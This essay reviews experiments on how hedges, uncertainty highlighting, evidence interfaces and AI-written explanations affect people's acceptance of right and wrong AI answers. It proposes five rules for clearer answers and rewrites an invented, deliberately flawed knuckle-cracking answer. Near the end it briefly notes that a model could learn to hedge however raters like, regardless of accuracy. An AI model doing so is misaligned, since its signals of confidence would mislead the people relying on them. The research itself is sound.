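In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested a simpler aid, a hedge at the start of an AI answer. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some people worked without AI, and the rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

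First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8% and lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without AI answered correctly most often, 74.2% of the time. Nearly all of them searched the internet, which few people did once they had an AI answer.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group, with d′ and c calculated from the reported percentages.

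| Group and answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First person, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| General, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| General, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

First-person hedges made people less willing to accept answers but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect from hedges that carry no information. General hedges seem to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but these are exploratory estimates from about 90 people per group, so the difference may be due to chance.

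The same figures allow a rough estimate of when hedging helps. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right less than 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) = 74% of the time. If an AI that was right 90% of the time hedged every answer, and people reacted as they did here, their accuracy would fall by about 2 points with first-person hedges and 9 points with general ones. Current models are right more than 74% of the time on many everyday questions, so they should hedge selectively.

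Selective hedging requires a model to identify its doubtful answers. With half the answers wrong, people would be correct about 72% of the time if the model hedged only the wrong ones, and about 66% if it hedged only the right ones. If hedges proved informative, people might learn to take them more seriously, which would widen the gap.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Readers can't tell from a hedge at the start of a long answer which sentence to check. Some systems highlight doubtful words or passages, but how much this helps depends on what the highlighting is based on. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting in AI-written code with 30 programmers. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts a programmer would probably need to change. Highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability did not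 help. A model can give a low probability to an unusual word even when the sentence is true.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lists the most doubtful claims in a long answer, describes how each might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it to review AI-written texts, and also reviewed texts in which each sentence had only a label of low, medium or high support. They could check five items in each text.

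| | U-Lens | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Correct judgments about checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the notes for the next reader (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

The difference in correct judgments was not significant. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but the study, with 18 participants, was too small to show whether it also helped them reach the right verdict. The study also had no version without labels, so it doesn't show whether simple labels are better than none.

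Thirteen participants said the tool had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But six worried that it fragmented their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. A tool like this can therefore make the errors it doesn't mark harder to find. The researchers had also chosen texts with several errors each, so someone reading a mostly accurate answer would probably check more marked details that turn out to be right.

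The *PaperTrail* interface, which presents evidence for each claim, shows that more detail can have drawbacks. Participants, all in research roles at NASA, edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. Their average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with the interface and 4.22 with ordinary source links. They also found the interface less usable, rating it 4.48 compared with 5.05 for the links. Their reliance on the draft was 0.75 with the interface and 0.73 with the links, where 1 means that they changed nothing.

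*PaperTrail* defines reliance by how much of the text people edited:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / number of words in the longer version)

The count leaves out common words such as "the". If a participant deletes one invented figure from a draft with 150 counted words, measured reliance falls only to 1 − 1/150 = 0.993, even though that figure may have been the most serious error. Someone who rewrote half the sentences for style but kept the figure would seem far less reliant. The study therefore shows that people didn't edit more when they trusted the model less, but it doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

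### Passages or explanations

The clearest comparison of checking aids is in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which tested full sources, three retrieved passages and AI-written explanations. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, and about 30% of the facts were wrong.

The paper gives each group's overall acceptance and accuracy, from which one can work out roughly how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Since 70% of the answers were right:

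acceptance = 0.7H + 0.3F

accuracy = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F)

| Aid | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | 25.4 seconds |

People who saw AI explanations accepted almost every right answer, but also more than half of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was close to that of the other groups, so they differed mostly in how readily they accepted answers. Their d′ is the least certain because their acceptance rate for right answers was so close to 100%. People who saw passages took less time than those who saw the full article and accepted no more wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones.

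The experiment made the explanations seem more authoritative than they were. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and report whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it was given. It sometimes generated an argument against a wrong answer instead. Participants may have accepted errors partly because they believed the answers had been checked. The group also had no access to the article, so people who doubted an explanation had nothing to compare it with.

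If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, explanations would lead to more correct decisions than the full article once the system was right more than about 82% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people would decide correctly in 95% of cases with explanations and 90% with the article. But of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, they would accept about 30 with explanations and about 13 with the article. Explanations are faster to use and may be good enough for a casual summary, but someone extracting drug doses for a medical review should have the source.

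### Five rules and a rewritten answer

These findings and standards suggest five rules for AI answers:

1. Use structure only where the content has it. Steps can be numbered, and comparable options can go in a table.
2. Give no more precision than the evidence supports.
3. Put each citation beside a claim that the source supports.
4. Don't use official language for something that didn't happen, such as a review or an approval.
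5. Put uncertainty beside the claim it concerns, with the reason for it.

Here is an invented answer to someone who asked whether cracking their knuckles would give them arthritis:

Readers can judge AI output more easily when it gives a source for each claim, names any reviewers, and explains its confidence ratings. For example, an AI-written "Clinical Safety Assessment" with numbered sections might look official without doing these things. It might claim that habitually cracking the metacarpophalangeal joints lowers osteoarthritis risk by 15.8% and doesn't affect grip strength, but cite a source, deWeber (2011), only for the grip strength claim. It might also say that "the clinical review team" approved the findings without naming the reviewers, and conclude "Safe. Confidence: high" without explaining the rating.

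The study is real, and the 15.8% comes from its results. It found arthritis in 18.1% of people who cracked their knuckles and 21.5% of those who didn't, and 18.1 is 15.8% lower than 21.5. But a difference that size could easily be chance. The study also looked at X-rays, not grip strength, so it doesn't support the claim beside the citation. A version that follows the five rules could read:

> Cracking your knuckles probably doesn't cause arthritis. In a 2011 study of 215 people, deWeber and colleagues found arthritis in the hands of about 18% of those who cracked their knuckles and 22% of those who didn't. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that cracking protects your joints. It is less clear whether cracking weakens your grip. In a 1990 study of 300 people, Castellanos and Axelrod found weaker grips among habitual crackers, but the study can't show that cracking caused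 this.

The new version is longer because it replaces "Confidence: high" with an explanation of what a study can and can't show. It has no headings because two short paragraphs don't need them. The table shows what each rule changed and how far experiments support that rule.

| Rule | Change in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Removed headings and numbering | Partly tested. Subheadings made complex summaries seem clearer but did not raise knowledge. Their effect on belief in errors is unknown. |
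| Precision | Replaced "15.8%" with the two rounded rates and a note about chance | Untested for belief in AI answers |
| Citations | Matched each study to what it measured | Partly tested. Real links and source passages helped people reject wrong answers. |
| Official form | Removed the title and the claimed approval | Untested by itself |
| Uncertainty | Replaced one overall rating with a reason beside each claim | Partly tested. First-person hedges on whole answers reduced acceptance of errors. |

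No experiment has tested the five rules together. The evaluation design that uses right and wrong answers in two forms would work well for this if the rewritten form replaced the plain one. It would also need a condition in which the model follows the rules but gets the facts wrong.

The false report on window glass shows why that condition matters. Following the rules would remove its document number, invented percentage and nonexistent source, but the remaining claim, that glass slowly flows downwards, would still be false. A model might discover the mistake by looking for a real source, but it would not do so by removing those details alone.

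### How the rules could backfire

Plain text can also make people believe errors. People agreed with most of the fictional AI system Theta's wrong answers, even without explanations or sources attached. Oppenheimer's readers thought better of authors who used simpler words, so replacing jargon could make a wrong answer more persuasive. The ChatGPT paraphrases that Mao and colleagues tested were easy to read but had lost much of the original content. A developer should therefore check that a plainer answer keeps its conditions and exceptions, and measure how often people accept its errors.

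Warnings can make people reject good answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, general hedges lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. First-person hedges harmed decisions less but reduced people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. That reluctance may be appropriate when a system is wrong half the time, but people would lose out if they gave up a reliable system for a worse source. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid excessive hedging, which it says readers may find condescending.

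Confidence labels can themselves make AI output seem more credible than it is. Some participants in the hedging experiment thought the AI expressed uncertainty to seem more human or to protect its credibility. Kim and colleagues warn that people could add hedges to make misleading text more persuasive. A model could also learn to hedge in whatever way raters like, regardless of how likely its answers are to be correct, although the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to confident answers.

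How useful a hedge is, like a heading or citation, depends on its cue validity, meaning how well it predicts whether the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers. The hedge's usefulness then depends on how often the model also hedges its right answers.

| Share of right answers that are hedged | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
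|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% | 92% |

In the first case, a reader should check every hedged answer. In the second, the hedge carries almost no information, and a reader who has learned to skim past it will usually be right to do so. Developers could publish these two percentages for each subject so that users know how much attention to give a model's "I'm not sure."
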